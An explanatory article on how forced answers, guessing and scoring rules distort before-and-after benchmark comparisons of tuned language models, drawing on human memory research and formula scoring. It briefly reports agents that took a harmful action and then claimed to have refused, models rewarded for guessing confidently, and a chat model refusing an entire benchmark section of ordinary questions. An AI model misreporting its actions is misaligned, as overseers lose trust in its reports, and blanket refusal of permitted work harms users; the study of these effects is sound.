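# Forced answer formats and guessing when measuring the effect of tuning on language models

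## How language models are tested before and after tuning

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Researchers test a model's knowledge by giving it a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions, and counting the right answers. They often do this before and after further training and report the difference in scores as the effect of that training. This difference can be misleading because a model that answers every question gets some right through luck or partial knowledge, while a model that responds "I don't know" to the same questions gets no credit. Training that only makes a model more likely to answer can therefore raise its score without teaching it any new facts.

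### Two kinds of test question

Multiple choice is one of the two formats that most knowledge benchmarks use. Each question comes with a short list of options, usually four. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical question about what a desert environment is like. The options describe it as grassy (A), tropical (B), "arid and parched" (C), or both dry and damp (D). The correct answer is C, but a model that guesses at random still has a one in four chance of picking it. MMLU, a widely used collection of such questions, covers 57 subjects.

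A short-answer test offers no options. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the set was built. Human trainers wrote questions with a single answer that would not change over time, other trainers answered them independently, and a question stayed in the set only if the two answers agreed. To make the set hard, the writers also had to show that at least one of four replies from OpenAI's own models was wrong. Blind guessing seldom works on such questions, though a model with partial knowledge can do much better. In the example from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a guess at a stranger's birthday has one chance in 365 of being right, and even a vague idea of the month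 would improve those odds.

### What tuning is

In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. A model with no other training is called a pretrained model. It continues text fluently but has not been trained specifically to answer questions helpfully. Tuning, or post-training, is the training that follows pretraining, and *WildTrace* (2026) lists three usual forms of it.

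In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example prompts with good replies and train the model to make those replies more probable. The model learns the format and style of the replies as well as any facts they contain.

Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, with a judgement about which reply in each pair is better. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict which reply people will prefer, and an algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher with the second model. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a second model and instead trains the language model directly on the pairs.

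Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the learned judge with a program. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives a unit test and an exact-match check as examples. The model writes several answers to a problem, the program checks each one, and training makes the successful answers more likely. The *Tulu 3* (2024) recipe rewards only answers that the checker verifies as correct, so "I don't know" gets no reward, the same as a wrong answer.

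All of these methods can train either every weight (number) in the model or only an adapter, a small set of added weights, while the original ones stay frozen. The common kind, the low-rank adapter, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and an adapter of rank 16, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used rank-16 adapters to tune ten models on about 340 short replies each. Because the original weights do not change, switching the adapter off restores the earlier model exactly.

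### Comparing a base model with a tuned model

In a before-and-after comparison, the base model is the model before the tuning under study, and the tuned model is the same model afterward. The base model may already have had other tuning. Wu and colleagues' ten models, for example, could all follow instructions before the experiment began. Many papers use "base" only for a purely pretrained model, which often causes confusion. Wu and colleagues' main measure is the share of items on which the tuned model picks a given reply minus the base model's share, on the same items and with the same instructions.

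Readers can examine individual tuning steps when developers publish scores for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports such scores for the Allen Institute for AI's open models. The 7-billion-parameter Instruct model went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. After the successive stages, it scored 67.1%, 69.1% and 69.1% on MMLU, and 16.5%, 20.7% and 14.1% on PopQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Taking the model after DPO as the base model isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, which left the MMLU score unchanged and lowered the PopQA score by 6.6 points. The model may have lost facts, become more likely to decline to answer, or begun to word its replies in a way that the scoring missed, and the percentages are consistent with any of these explanations.

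### Reading an answer from a model

Someone also has to decide what a model's answer was, and there are two ways to do it.

Probability-based reading never lets the model write. The tester shows it the question and the options, ends the prompt with the word "Answer:", and looks up how probable the model makes each of the letters A to D as the next piece of text. The most probable letter counts as the answer:

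answer = the letter c among A, B, C, D with the highest P(c | question, options, "Answer:")

Wu and colleagues use a variant that compares whole replies instead of letters. They average the log probability over the tokens of each candidate reply so that long replies aren't penalized for their length. Both versions always return one of the listed options, even when the model spreads its probability almost evenly over them, so "I don't know" can be the answer only if it is listed.

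In text-based reading, the model writes a reply, and a person, a pattern-matching script or another language model identifies the answer in it. Molfese and colleagues had four people do this for 1,000 replies from eight small models and measured how closely automatic methods agreed with them, on a chance-corrected scale where 100 is perfect agreement. When the prompt required a fixed answer format, a script scored 97.9 and the probability method 94.1. Without that requirement, the script scored 90.7 and the probability method 74.7. When the models reasoned in writing before answering, the script scored 84.3 and the best language-model reader about 90.

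Whether a model's answer is read from its probabilities or its text can change its score more than many kinds of tuning do. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on six models. For Llama2-7b-Chat, a small chat model from Meta, they disagreed on 51.4% of MMLU questions, and accuracy was 34.9% by probability and 41.0% by text. For a Mistral model of the same size, they disagreed on 10.2%, and the accuracies were within half a point of each other. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports a much wider accuracy gap for Google's Gemma-7b-Inst, which scored 30.2% by probability and 50.8% by text. These models are old, and disagreement shrank with size in the Llama family, so the figures can't be assumed to hold for current systems. But they show why a base model and its tuned successor need to be scored by the same method.

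Wang and colleagues found that Llama2-7b-Chat, which had strong safety training, refused in its written responses to answer any question in MMLU's moral scenarios section. Text-based reading therefore produced no answers for that section, while probability-based reading still produced a letter for each question.

### Three grades and two kinds of accuracy

A written reply to a factual question can be graded as correct, wrong or withheld. Wei and colleagues call the third grade "not attempted". They illustrate the grades with a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct and "Virgil van Dijk" is wrong. A reply that names both men but expresses some doubt about van Dijk is also wrong, because a hedge does not cancel a false claim. "I don't know the answer to that question" counts as withheld.

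Whether a reply counts as wrong or withheld depends on the grader's instructions. In *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) tightened the rule for replies that list several candidates. A reply that never commits to one candidate counts as withheld, so a model gains nothing by listing possibilities. The grader in *Cortex* (2026) also counts a reply as withheld when it is too vague to make a factual claim. The grader in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) counts any attempt as an answer, even a random guess. This instruction is sensible because a grader has only the reply and cannot tell a guess from a recalled answer, but it means that replies graded "correct" include lucky guesses.

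Let R, W and H be the numbers of right, wrong and withheld replies. Three rates follow:

- accuracy = R / (R + W + H)
- accuracy on answered questions = R / (R + W)
- withholding rate = H / (R + W + H)

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers multiplied by its accuracy on those questions. A model can therefore raise its accuracy by being right more often when it answers, or by answering more often. Wrong replies (W) and withheld replies (H) appear in the accuracy formula only as a sum, so turning a withheld reply into a wrong one doesn't change the score.

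Accuracy counts wrong and withheld answers alike, which can hide large differences between models. In OpenAI's comparison of two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, o4-mini got 24% of questions right, got 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. The figures for gpt-5-thinking-mini were 22%, 26% and 52%. o4-mini's accuracy was two points higher, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Of the questions each model answered, o4-mini got about 24% right, compared with 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

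Accuracy on answered questions has the opposite weakness, since a model can raise it by answering only easy questions. Haas and colleagues report almost the same score on this measure for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, at 54.1% and 53.8%. But Claude Opus 4 answered 35.5% of the questions and GPT-5 answered 94.6%, so their accuracies over all questions were 19.2% and 50.9%. These figures don't show how many of the questions Claude Opus 4 left unanswered it could have answered correctly if pressed.

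### More knowledge or more guessing

A confound is a second difference between two things being compared that could also have produced the result. Ettinger and colleagues point to two in studies of reinforcement learning: test questions had leaked into earlier training data, and fixing the prompt's wording improved scores more than the reinforcement learning did. Another confound in research on tuning is a change in willingness to answer, meaning how sure a model must be before it answers instead of withholding.

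Suppose a model takes a multiple-choice test of 100 questions, each with four options, and may also answer that it doesn't know. Before tuning, it gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and says it doesn't know on the other 40. After tuning, it gets 60 right. Either of two hypothetical effects of tuning would produce that gain.

| | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Accuracy | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
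| Base model | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 83% |
| Tuned model that learned ten answers | 60 | 10 | 30 | 60% | 86% |
| Tuned model that guesses blindly wherever the base model withheld | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% |

Blind guessing on 40 four-option questions yields ten right answers on average, so accuracy alone would show the same ten-point improvement for both tuned models. In this example, the full set of grades shows which model guessed. Real cases are harder to interpret because one round of tuning can both teach a model some facts and make it more willing to answer when unsure, and because many tests don't accept "I don't know" as an answer.

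Tuning can change a model's willingness to answer without changing its knowledge. Wu and colleagues trained two versions of each of three small models on reactions to everyday events, written from the belief of being either incapable or capable. On multiple-choice questions without an "I don't know" option, the two versions got nearly equal numbers right (differences of −1.8 to +2.2 percentage points). When the option was added, the "incapable" versions gave it 6.8 to 15.8 points more probability than the "capable" versions did. Even on questions that both versions had answered correctly, they gave it 2.7 to 5.6 times as much. A test that permitted "I don't know" and reported only accuracy could have made this look like a gap in knowledge. The study compared two tuned versions rather than a tuned model and its base model, but the same mechanism makes before-and-after scores ambiguous.

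When a developer reports that tuning raised a score by ten points, some of the gain may reflect knowledge and some may reflect greater readiness to answer. The difference matters to someone choosing a model to look up drug doses, since the two tuned models in the example have the same headline score but one makes four times as many errors as the other. It also matters to a researcher who takes the gain as evidence that a training method teaches facts. The base model's withholding rate, measured with the same prompt and scoring, limits how much of the gain can come from newly answered questions. If the base model withheld answers on only 2% of the questions, they can account for at most two points, but if it withheld on 40%, they could account for all ten.

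## Forced answers, free answers and the decision to withhold

Suppose a base model withholds an answer on 40 of 100 questions. It may have had no answer to any of them, or it may have held back 25 correct answers. A reply depends on both the information the model has and the confidence it requires before answering, and a grade of "withheld" doesn't show which of these prevented an answer. Psychologists had the same problem in tests of human memory. They addressed it by asking the same questions twice, once under forced answering, in which people must answer every question, and once under free answering, in which they may leave questions blank.

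### Monitoring and control in human memory

*Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) describes how a person decides whether to give or withhold an answer. The person retrieves the best candidate answer, judges how likely it is to be right (monitoring), and compares that probability with a threshold (control). They give the answer if the probability reaches the threshold and withhold it otherwise. A high penalty for errors should raise the threshold. Forced answering sets it to zero, because the person must answer even if they can only make a wild guess. The threshold reflects the person's willingness to answer, which can change while their knowledge stays the same.

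A higher threshold usually lowers accuracy and raises accuracy on answered questions. Koriat and Goldsmith, who call the first "quantity" and the second "accuracy", simulated a person whose candidate answers are spread evenly over eleven levels of confidence, from 0 to 100%. The person's confidence is exactly right, so 70% of the answers held with 70% confidence are correct. Under forced answering, this person gets 50% right. A threshold of 50% raises accuracy on answered questions to 75% and lowers accuracy to 41%. A threshold of 90% raises accuracy on answered questions to 95% but lowers accuracy to 17%. Accuracy falls slowly at first because the least confident answers are mostly wrong, and it falls faster as the threshold starts to exclude answers that are mostly right.

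How many right answers a person must give up to improve accuracy depends on monitoring, which is how well they can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. A person with perfect monitoring would withhold only errors. If confidence had no relation to correctness, withholding would discard right and wrong answers alike, and accuracy on answered questions wouldn't improve.

To test the model, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students at the University of Haifa 60 general-knowledge questions, such as the name of the first emperor of Rome. Some students wrote their own answers, and others chose among five options. Everyone first answered every question and rated the chance that each answer was right, then took the same test again and could skip questions. In the second round, a correct answer earned one shekel, and an error cost some students one shekel and others ten.

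| | Forced: accuracy | Free, small penalty: accuracy | Free, small penalty: accuracy on answered questions | Free, large penalty: accuracy | Free, large penalty: accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers | 46.7% | 38.0% | 76.4% | 38.5% | 88.1% |
| Five options | 63.5% | 47.3% | 84.4% | 43.6% | 91.1% |

The students changed only about 1% of their answers between rounds, so nearly all of the differences come from what they chose to withhold. Their confidence guided this choice, with an average rating of 89% for the answers they went on to give and 29% for those they withheld. A rule of answering only when confidence reached a threshold reproduced 92% of the decisions, and the average threshold was 61% under the small penalty and 84% under the large one.

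On the written test, the large penalty does not seem to have reduced the number of correct answers, but the students who faced it had already scored higher in the forced round. Adjusted for that difference and combined across both kinds of test, accuracy was 44.6% under the small penalty and 39.1% under the large one. Among the students who chose from five options, being free to skip reduced the number of correct answers by about a quarter, even under the small penalty. Some of the lost answers would have been lucky guesses, since a blind pick among five options is right one time in five, and others were answers that the students knew but didn't trust.

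In another experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith varied monitoring instead of the penalty. They gave 30 students 90 questions, a third of which were traps, such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently give as Sydney. The students applied nearly the same threshold to the traps (63%) as to ordinary questions (68%). Moving from forced to free answering raised accuracy on answered questions from 28% to 75% for the ordinary questions, but only from 12% to 21% for the traps. Because the traps were also harder, Koriat and Goldsmith assembled a comparison set with almost the same forced score, 11%, and on that set accuracy on answered questions reached 63%. People can therefore know two sets of questions equally well and still get very different results under free answering if they judge their own answers well on one set and badly on the other.

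The order of the rounds also had some effect. Students who took the forced round first used an average threshold of 75% in the free round, compared with 56% for those who took the free round first. This problem largely disappears when a language model is tested in separate sessions, because it carries nothing over from one round to the next.

### Discrimination and criterion

Signal detection theory is a method for separating how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they say yes. For the decision to answer, it needs two rates. H is the share of a model's correct candidate answers that it gives instead of withholding, and F is the share of its wrong candidates that it gives. Discrimination (d′) and the criterion (c) follow from them:

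- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Discrimination is zero when the model gives the same share of right candidates as of wrong ones, and grows as the model filters out more of the wrong ones. The criterion is positive when the model leans toward withholding and negative when it leans toward answering.

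Two hypothetical models differ only in c. Each has 60 correct and 40 wrong candidate answers to the same 100 questions, and a d′ of 1.5. The eager model has a c of −0.5. It gives 89% of its correct candidates and 40% of its wrong ones, since z(H) is 1.25 and z(F) is −0.25. The cautious model has a c of +0.5 and gives 60% of its correct candidates and 11% of its wrong ones.

| | Accuracy if forced | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Accuracy on answered questions |
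|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager model (c = −0.5) | 60% | 54 | 16 | 30 | 77% |
| Cautious model (c = +0.5) | 60% | 36 | 4 | 60 | 90% |

A free-answering test would show an 18-point gap in accuracy between these models, although both contain the same knowledge. If the cautious model were the base model and the eager one the tuned version, the gap would look like a strong effect of training.

The forced score, rather than d′ or c, measures knowledge, and it is 60% for both models in the example. In studies where people say whether they have seen a word before, d′ measures memory. Koriat and Goldsmith warn against interpreting it the same way for the decision to answer, where it measures monitoring.

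Koriat and Goldsmith doubted that standard signal detection methods suited free answering. *No Special K!* (2007) defended a version of them, using two experiments with the Scholastic Aptitude Test in which the penalty for an error was either a quarter of a point or four points. To calculate the indices, the experimenters had to collect people's best guesses on the questions they had left blank. Studies of language models must also collect such guesses, because free answering alone can't show whether a withheld answer was right.

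*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through software tools, on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has a sound task and a near-copy with one flaw that should stop the agent, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence. Here H is the share of sound tasks on which the agent acts properly, and F is the share of flawed tasks on which it fails to hold back. The two best of 17 models handled almost the same share of pairs correctly, 59.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 59.4% for Claude Opus 4.7. But Gemini passed 90.5% of the sound tasks and 65.4% of the flawed ones, while Opus passed 76.5% and 79.0%. These rates put d′ at about 1.7 for Gemini and 1.5 for Opus, and c at −0.46 and 0.04, so the two models differ much more in readiness to act than in ability to recognize a flaw.

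A new generation of a model can change both d′ and c. By the same arithmetic, d′ rose from 1.2 to 1.7 and c rose from −0.77 to −0.46 between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, Liu and colleagues found that later models did better on sound tasks and worse on flawed ones, a pattern that a lower criterion alone would produce. All these values are approximate, because an agent can also fail a sound task through lack of skill.

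### Three strengths of forcing

Whether a language model can withhold an answer, as a student always can by handing in a blank sheet, depends on how the tester forces the answer.

The strongest way to force an answer is to compute it, as in probability-based reading. A model that would have written "I don't know" is still assigned a letter, and the score does not show what it would have written.

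A tester can also restrict the output. The model generates its own reply, but the software that selects each token blocks any token outside an allowed set. If the format has a reasoning field before the answer field, the model can express doubt in the first but still has to put a letter in the second. Restricted formats and forcing by computation both fix the withholding rate at zero unless the tester adds an option such as "I don't know", which turns the test into free answering.

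The weakest method is an instruction, such as "Reply with a single letter." A model can fail to follow it, as Llama2-7b-Chat did when it refused to answer MMLU's questions on moral scenarios in the comparison by Wang and colleagues. An instruction is therefore the only one of the three methods that leaves a withholding rate to measure under forced answering. This rate is hard to interpret because it depends on how closely the model follows instructions as well as on its confidence. A model with very low confidence that follows instructions closely will answer every question, so its withholding rate will be as low as that of a model that can answer them all correctly.

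### The same questions, forced and then free

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, applied the forced-then-free design to language models. They turned SimpleQA into a four-option test by having a small model invent three wrong options for each question, and gave the same 1,000 questions to four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 3 27B. In the forced round, they asked the models for a number from 1 to 4. In the free round, they also let the models choose 5, and advised them to do so if they saw no clearly correct answer.

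Kumaran and colleagues took their main confidence measure from the forced round, before the models could withhold an answer. It is the probability that a model assigned to its chosen number, corrected by temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant. They chose the constant, 4.1 for GPT-4o, so that confidence matched accuracy as closely as possible on 1,000 other questions.

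GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right in the forced round. In the free round, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong and withheld on 56.6%. Its accuracy over all questions fell by more than half, while its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%. If GPT-4o had the same candidate answers in both rounds, its candidate was correct for about 337 of the 566 withheld questions, or 60%, far above the 25% expected from blind guessing. If GPT-4o were a base model, tuning it only to answer every question would raise its free-round accuracy by 34 points without teaching it any new facts.

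Under the same assumption, H is 47% and F is 37%, so d′ is only about 0.26. A similar calculation for Koriat and Goldsmith's students, on the five-option test with the small penalty, gives a d′ of roughly 1.4. The GPT-4o estimate is rough because the model's preferred option changed between rounds on 18% of the questions, but the model was clearly much worse than the students at withholding wrong answers and giving right ones.

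Confidence nevertheless predicted when GPT-4o withheld an answer, and did so much better than the question's difficulty, features of its wording and topic, or its match with the documents retrieved for it. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or withhold at a confidence of 77%. The chance of withholding changed gradually around that point, falling by about 12 percentage points for each 10-point rise in confidence. The models also rated their own answers in words on a ten-step scale. These ratings predicted correctness less well than the probabilities did, but they improved the prediction of withholding in all four models.

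To test whether confidence causes a model to answer, Kumaran and colleagues altered Gemma's internal activity. They took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to withholding and 25 on which the preference was weak, all answered correctly. They used the difference in average activity between the two sets as a direction to represent confidence, then pushed Gemma's activity along or against it on 500 other questions. Gemma's normal withholding rate of 28.2% fell to 7.0% with the strongest push toward confidence and rose to 66.5% with the strongest push away from it.

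Gemma's accuracy on answered questions changed much less, from 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme to 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme. Multiplying by the share of questions answered gives an accuracy over all questions of about 20% at the low extreme and 50% at the high one. The model's weights never changed, so this difference involved no learning.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute about 67% of the effect to shifts in Gemma's confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. A model can therefore start answering more often because its threshold drops or because its confidence rises without good reason. The criterion c doesn't distinguish between these causes, since it depends only on which answers the model gives.

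In another round, the researchers instructed the models to withhold whenever their confidence was below a stated level, which ranged from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o withheld more as the level rose, but it was more cautious than the instruction required. When its confidence was 80%, it withheld half the time at a stated level of only about 46%. Gemma barely followed the same instruction, withholding on fewer than 5% of the questions until the level reached 80%, and it responded properly only after the researchers reworded the prompt. With the ordinary free prompt, the four models' withholding rates ranged from 27% to 82%, and a fifth model, from Meta's Llama family, withheld so rarely (4%) that the researchers left it out of the analysis. A withholding rate thus depends on both the model and the prompt, so it is hard to interpret without the prompt.

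### An added "Unknown" option

Adding an "Unknown" option can sharply lower a model's accuracy. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, tested three commercial models with and without this option on two sets of true/false logic problems and four sets of multiple-choice questions. With the option, accuracy on the true/false problems fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points. The models chose "Unknown" for 34.5% of these problems, although each one was definitely true or false. GPT-5.4-nano had the largest drop, from 61.9% to 23.2% on one of the logic sets. On the multiple-choice questions, no model lost more than 4.2 points on any set or chose "Unknown" more than 7.4% of the time.

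Ling and colleagues argue that offering an "Unknown" option triggers much of this withholding, whether or not the model is unsure. When they removed the option and reran the items on which the models had chosen it, the models got about 66% right. They also replaced "Unknown" with irrelevant words such as "Cerulean", and the models chose these words almost as often.

The rerun supports a weaker conclusion than it first seems to, because random guessing would get 50% of true/false items right. If the models could solve some items and guessed blindly on the rest, a score of 66% means they could solve about a third and had good reason to withhold an answer on the other two thirds.

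True/false and multiple-choice results may also differ more because of the questions than because of the format. Relabeling the true/false options as A, B and C left the withholding rate mostly unchanged. But both logic collections include other items for which "Unknown" is the correct answer because the premises don't settle the conclusion. A model that picks "Unknown" on a problem from these collections may therefore be making a mistake in logic, and the models' explanations fit this reading. When the researchers asked whether the fault lay with the model or the item, the models answered that it lay with the item in at least 94.6% of cases. One model that chose "Cerulean" answered that it couldn't determine the truth value from the premises and was using the word as a placeholder.

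### What counts as withholding

The logic problems show that the word "Unknown" isn't enough to identify a withheld answer. A better test is whether the reply makes a claim about the question that could be false. Unlike "I don't know", the reply "The premises don't settle it" makes such a claim, so a grader can mark it wrong.

By this test, "Canberra, though I'm not certain" is an answer. "Sydney or Canberra" is harder to classify, and the rule in SimpleQA Verified would count it as withheld. Vague replies cause a similar problem. Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) extended the model of monitoring and control to grain size, their term for how general or precise an answer is. Someone who is unsure of a year can correctly name the decade without giving the year the question asked for. Graders of short-answer tests need a rule about the required precision before they begin. Multiple-choice tests avoid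 this problem because the options set the precision.

An agent's statements can also fail to match its actions. On 17.8% of the flawed tasks in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, the agent took no harmful action but never said that it was declining. On another 2.6%, it took the action and then claimed to have refused. Neither counts as a proper refusal in the benchmark. The nearest equivalent in a question-answering test is a reply that begins with "I can't be sure" but still answers "C".

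Unreadable replies need a category of their own, because they contain no claim but aren't evidence of a decision to withhold either. A reply may be empty or may be cut off before the answer. Kumaran and colleagues allowed the other models three tokens per reply but gave DeepSeek 5,000, because it wrote at length despite the instruction to give only a number. With three tokens, many of its replies would probably have ended before the answer, and counting them as withheld answers would have made the model look very hesitant.

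"None of the above" is an incorrect answer whenever the correct option is on the list. In Kumaran and colleagues' free round, every question had a correct option, but the prompt warned that some might not. A model that chose 5 may have withheld an answer because it was unsure, or it may have answered incorrectly by rejecting all four options. GPT-4o's 56.6% is therefore an upper limit on its withholding rate, and measuring the true rate would require separate options for "I don't know" and "none of the above".

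## When guessing raises a test score

Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 four-option questions. It gets 630 right and 70 wrong, and withholds an answer on the other 300, so its accuracy is 63%. The tester then makes it answer those 300 too, and it gets 120 right and 180 wrong. Its accuracy rises to 75% and its wrong answers rise from 70 to 250, although it has learned nothing. Whether the extra answers help or hurt its score depends on the scoring rule, which sets the points for correct, wrong and withheld answers.

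### Guessing without a penalty

When a tester scores by accuracy, with one point per correct answer, the argument for guessing has three premises:

1. A wrong answer costs no more than a withheld one.
2. The guess has some chance of being right.
3. The test-taker wants the highest expected score, which is the average score over many repetitions of the test.

If the chance of being right is p, a guess earns p points on average and withholding earns zero. The test-taker should therefore answer every question, even when p is as low as one in 365, as in OpenAI's example of guessing a stranger's birthday. Premise 1 alone guarantees that a guess can't lower the score, so a cautious person has as much reason to guess as a bold one. This is no longer true if wrong answers lose points.

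*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves the result for any question with a finite number of possible answers. The grader gives zero to every form of withholding and one point to at least one answer. Even if the test-taker has no idea which answer earns the point, the answers' chances of being correct must add up to at least 100%. At least one answer therefore has a chance above zero, and giving it yields a higher expected score than withholding. The proof covers short-answer tests as well as multiple choice, but it requires that a correct answer exists. On a question that has none, a guess scores zero, the same as withholding.

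Premise 3 is natural for students but less obvious for language models, which need not be optimizing for a high score. Kalai and colleagues attribute the pressure to guess to developers' choices. Developers use scores to select training data, algorithms and finished models, so if accuracy is their main measure, they will tend to keep the versions that guess.

### Setting a threshold with a penalty

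A penalty for errors removes premise 1. Let a correct answer earn one point, a withheld answer zero, and a wrong answer cost L points. The expected score from answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × L

Answering pays when this is above zero, which happens when p is greater than L / (1 + L). That value is the threshold, t. Solving for L gives the penalty that produces any threshold the tester wants:

L = t / (1 − t)

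For example, a tester who wants answers only when they are more than 75% likely to be right should subtract 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points per error. This calculation long predates language models. Massengill and Shuford (1966), in *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*, derived the best strategies for six ways of scoring a test.

The table shows what different penalties do to the model with 1,000 questions.

| Points lost per error | Threshold | Score when it withholds on 300 | Score when it answers everything |
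|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 630 | 750 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 607 | 667 |
| 1 | 50% | 560 | 500 |
| 3 | 75% | 420 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | 0 | −1,500 |

The model was right on 40% of the 300 questions it had declined to answer. Answering them all raises its score if the threshold is below 40% and lowers it if the threshold is above 40%. A penalty of two-thirds of a point per wrong answer puts the threshold at 40%, so the model would score about 583 whether or not it answered them.

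A tester can get the same effect by scoring errors as zero and awarding t points for each withheld answer. With a reward of half a point, the model scores 780 points when it withholds on the 300 questions and 750 when it answers them. These scores are a simple rescaling of those under a one-point penalty, so they favor withholding in the same way. However, people don't necessarily treat equivalent rules alike. *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* describes three experiments with hypothetical tests, in which the framing of the scoring rule affected how sure people thought they needed to be before answering.

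No single threshold suits every use. Some testers score language models by subtracting one point per error, which puts the threshold at 50%. Kalai and colleagues prefer this to no penalty but point out that some errors do more harm than others. For example, overstating how many people an elevator can carry does more harm than inventing the meaning of an acronym.

### Formula scoring

Schools have long used a milder penalty, known as formula scoring. For a test with k options per question, R right answers and W wrong ones, the score is:

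R − W / (k − 1)

*NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* (Frary, 1988) traces the rule to early critics of multiple choice, who thought that guessing made scores too high. Its inventors assumed that a person either knows an answer or picks blindly among all the options. With four options, a blind guesser gets about one question right for every three wrong, so dividing the number of wrong answers by three estimates the number of lucky guesses. In one of Frary's examples, a student taking a five-option test gets 25 questions right and 12 wrong, and leaves 13 blank. Dividing the 12 wrong answers by four gives an estimate of three lucky guesses, and subtracting these from 25 leaves a score of 22.

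Formula scoring is also a case of the threshold rule. It deducts 1/(k − 1) points per error, and putting that penalty into L / (1 + L) gives t = 1/k, which is the chance that a blind guess is right. Blind guessing therefore adds nothing to the score on average. On 40 four-option questions, a blind guesser would average 10 correct answers and 30 errors, for a score of 10 − 30/3 = 0. The SAT, an American college admissions test, used this rule until 2016, deducting a quarter of a point for each error on its five-option questions.

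Formula scoring, whose old name is "correction for guessing", removes only part of the benefit of guessing in the 1,000-question example. When the model withholds on 300 questions, the formula estimates about 23 lucky answers from its 70 errors and gives a corrected score of 607. When the model answers everything, the formula estimates about 83 lucky answers from its 250 errors and gives 667. If the two scores came from a base model and a tuned model, the correction would leave an apparent gain of 60 points, half the original gain of 120 right answers. Some of the gain remains because the model's guesses were right 40% of the time, while the formula assumes 25%.

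Under forced answering, formula scoring adds no information. If a model answers all N questions, it gets N − R wrong, and the formula becomes (k × R − N) / (k − 1), which is accuracy on a different scale. As Frary points out, such a rescaling does not change anyone's relative standing. On a four-option test, it multiplies the gap between two models by four-thirds, whether the gap comes from knowledge or from guessing.

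### Partial knowledge

Partial knowledge makes a guess more likely to be right than chance, but not certain to be right. The simplest kind is the ability to rule out some of the options. The table gives the average points from guessing among the remaining options on a four-option question.

| Options left | Chance of being right | No penalty | Formula scoring (1/3 point) | One-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
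| 4 | 25% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.33 | 0.11 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under formula scoring, ruling out even one option makes a guess worthwhile. Frary imagines a student who doesn't know the answer to any of 15 four-option questions but can rule out one option on each. Guessing among the other three gives an average of five right answers and ten wrong ones, a gain of 1⅔ points. For years, examiners still told students not to guess when they were unsure. In 1967 the psychometrician Frederick Davis objected that this advice favored students who ignored it. Under most current instructions, students should guess if they can rule out an option or have a hunch, and leave a question blank only if they would be choosing at random.

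False beliefs can make a guess worse than chance. A student who is sure that the correct option is wrong will guess among the others and lose points under formula scoring. A classmate with the same false belief who leaves the question blank will score higher. The trap questions in Koriat and Goldsmith's experiment, such as one about the capital of Australia, were of this kind.

Partial knowledge also makes an average hard to interpret. The model in the example got 40% of its 300 forced answers right. It may have had a 40% chance of answering each question correctly, or it may have known 60 of the answers and guessed blindly on the other 240, which would add another 60 right answers on average.

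When each error loses a full point, the best strategy depends on how the chances of success are spread across the 300 questions. If every answer has a 40% chance of being right, the model does best by withholding all 300, for a score of 560. If it knows 60 of the answers and can tell which, it does best by giving those and withholding the rest. It would then have 690 right and 70 wrong, for a score of 620, which is higher than if it withheld or answered all 300. The threshold applies to each question separately, so the overall success rate of the forced answers doesn't show how many of them were worth giving.

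In the version with 60 known answers, formula scoring works as its inventors intended. The 240 blind guesses add nothing to the score on average, and the increase from 607 to 667 equals the 60 known answers that the model had not given before tuning. Even that increase wouldn't show that tuning had taught the model anything, because the base model already had the answers.

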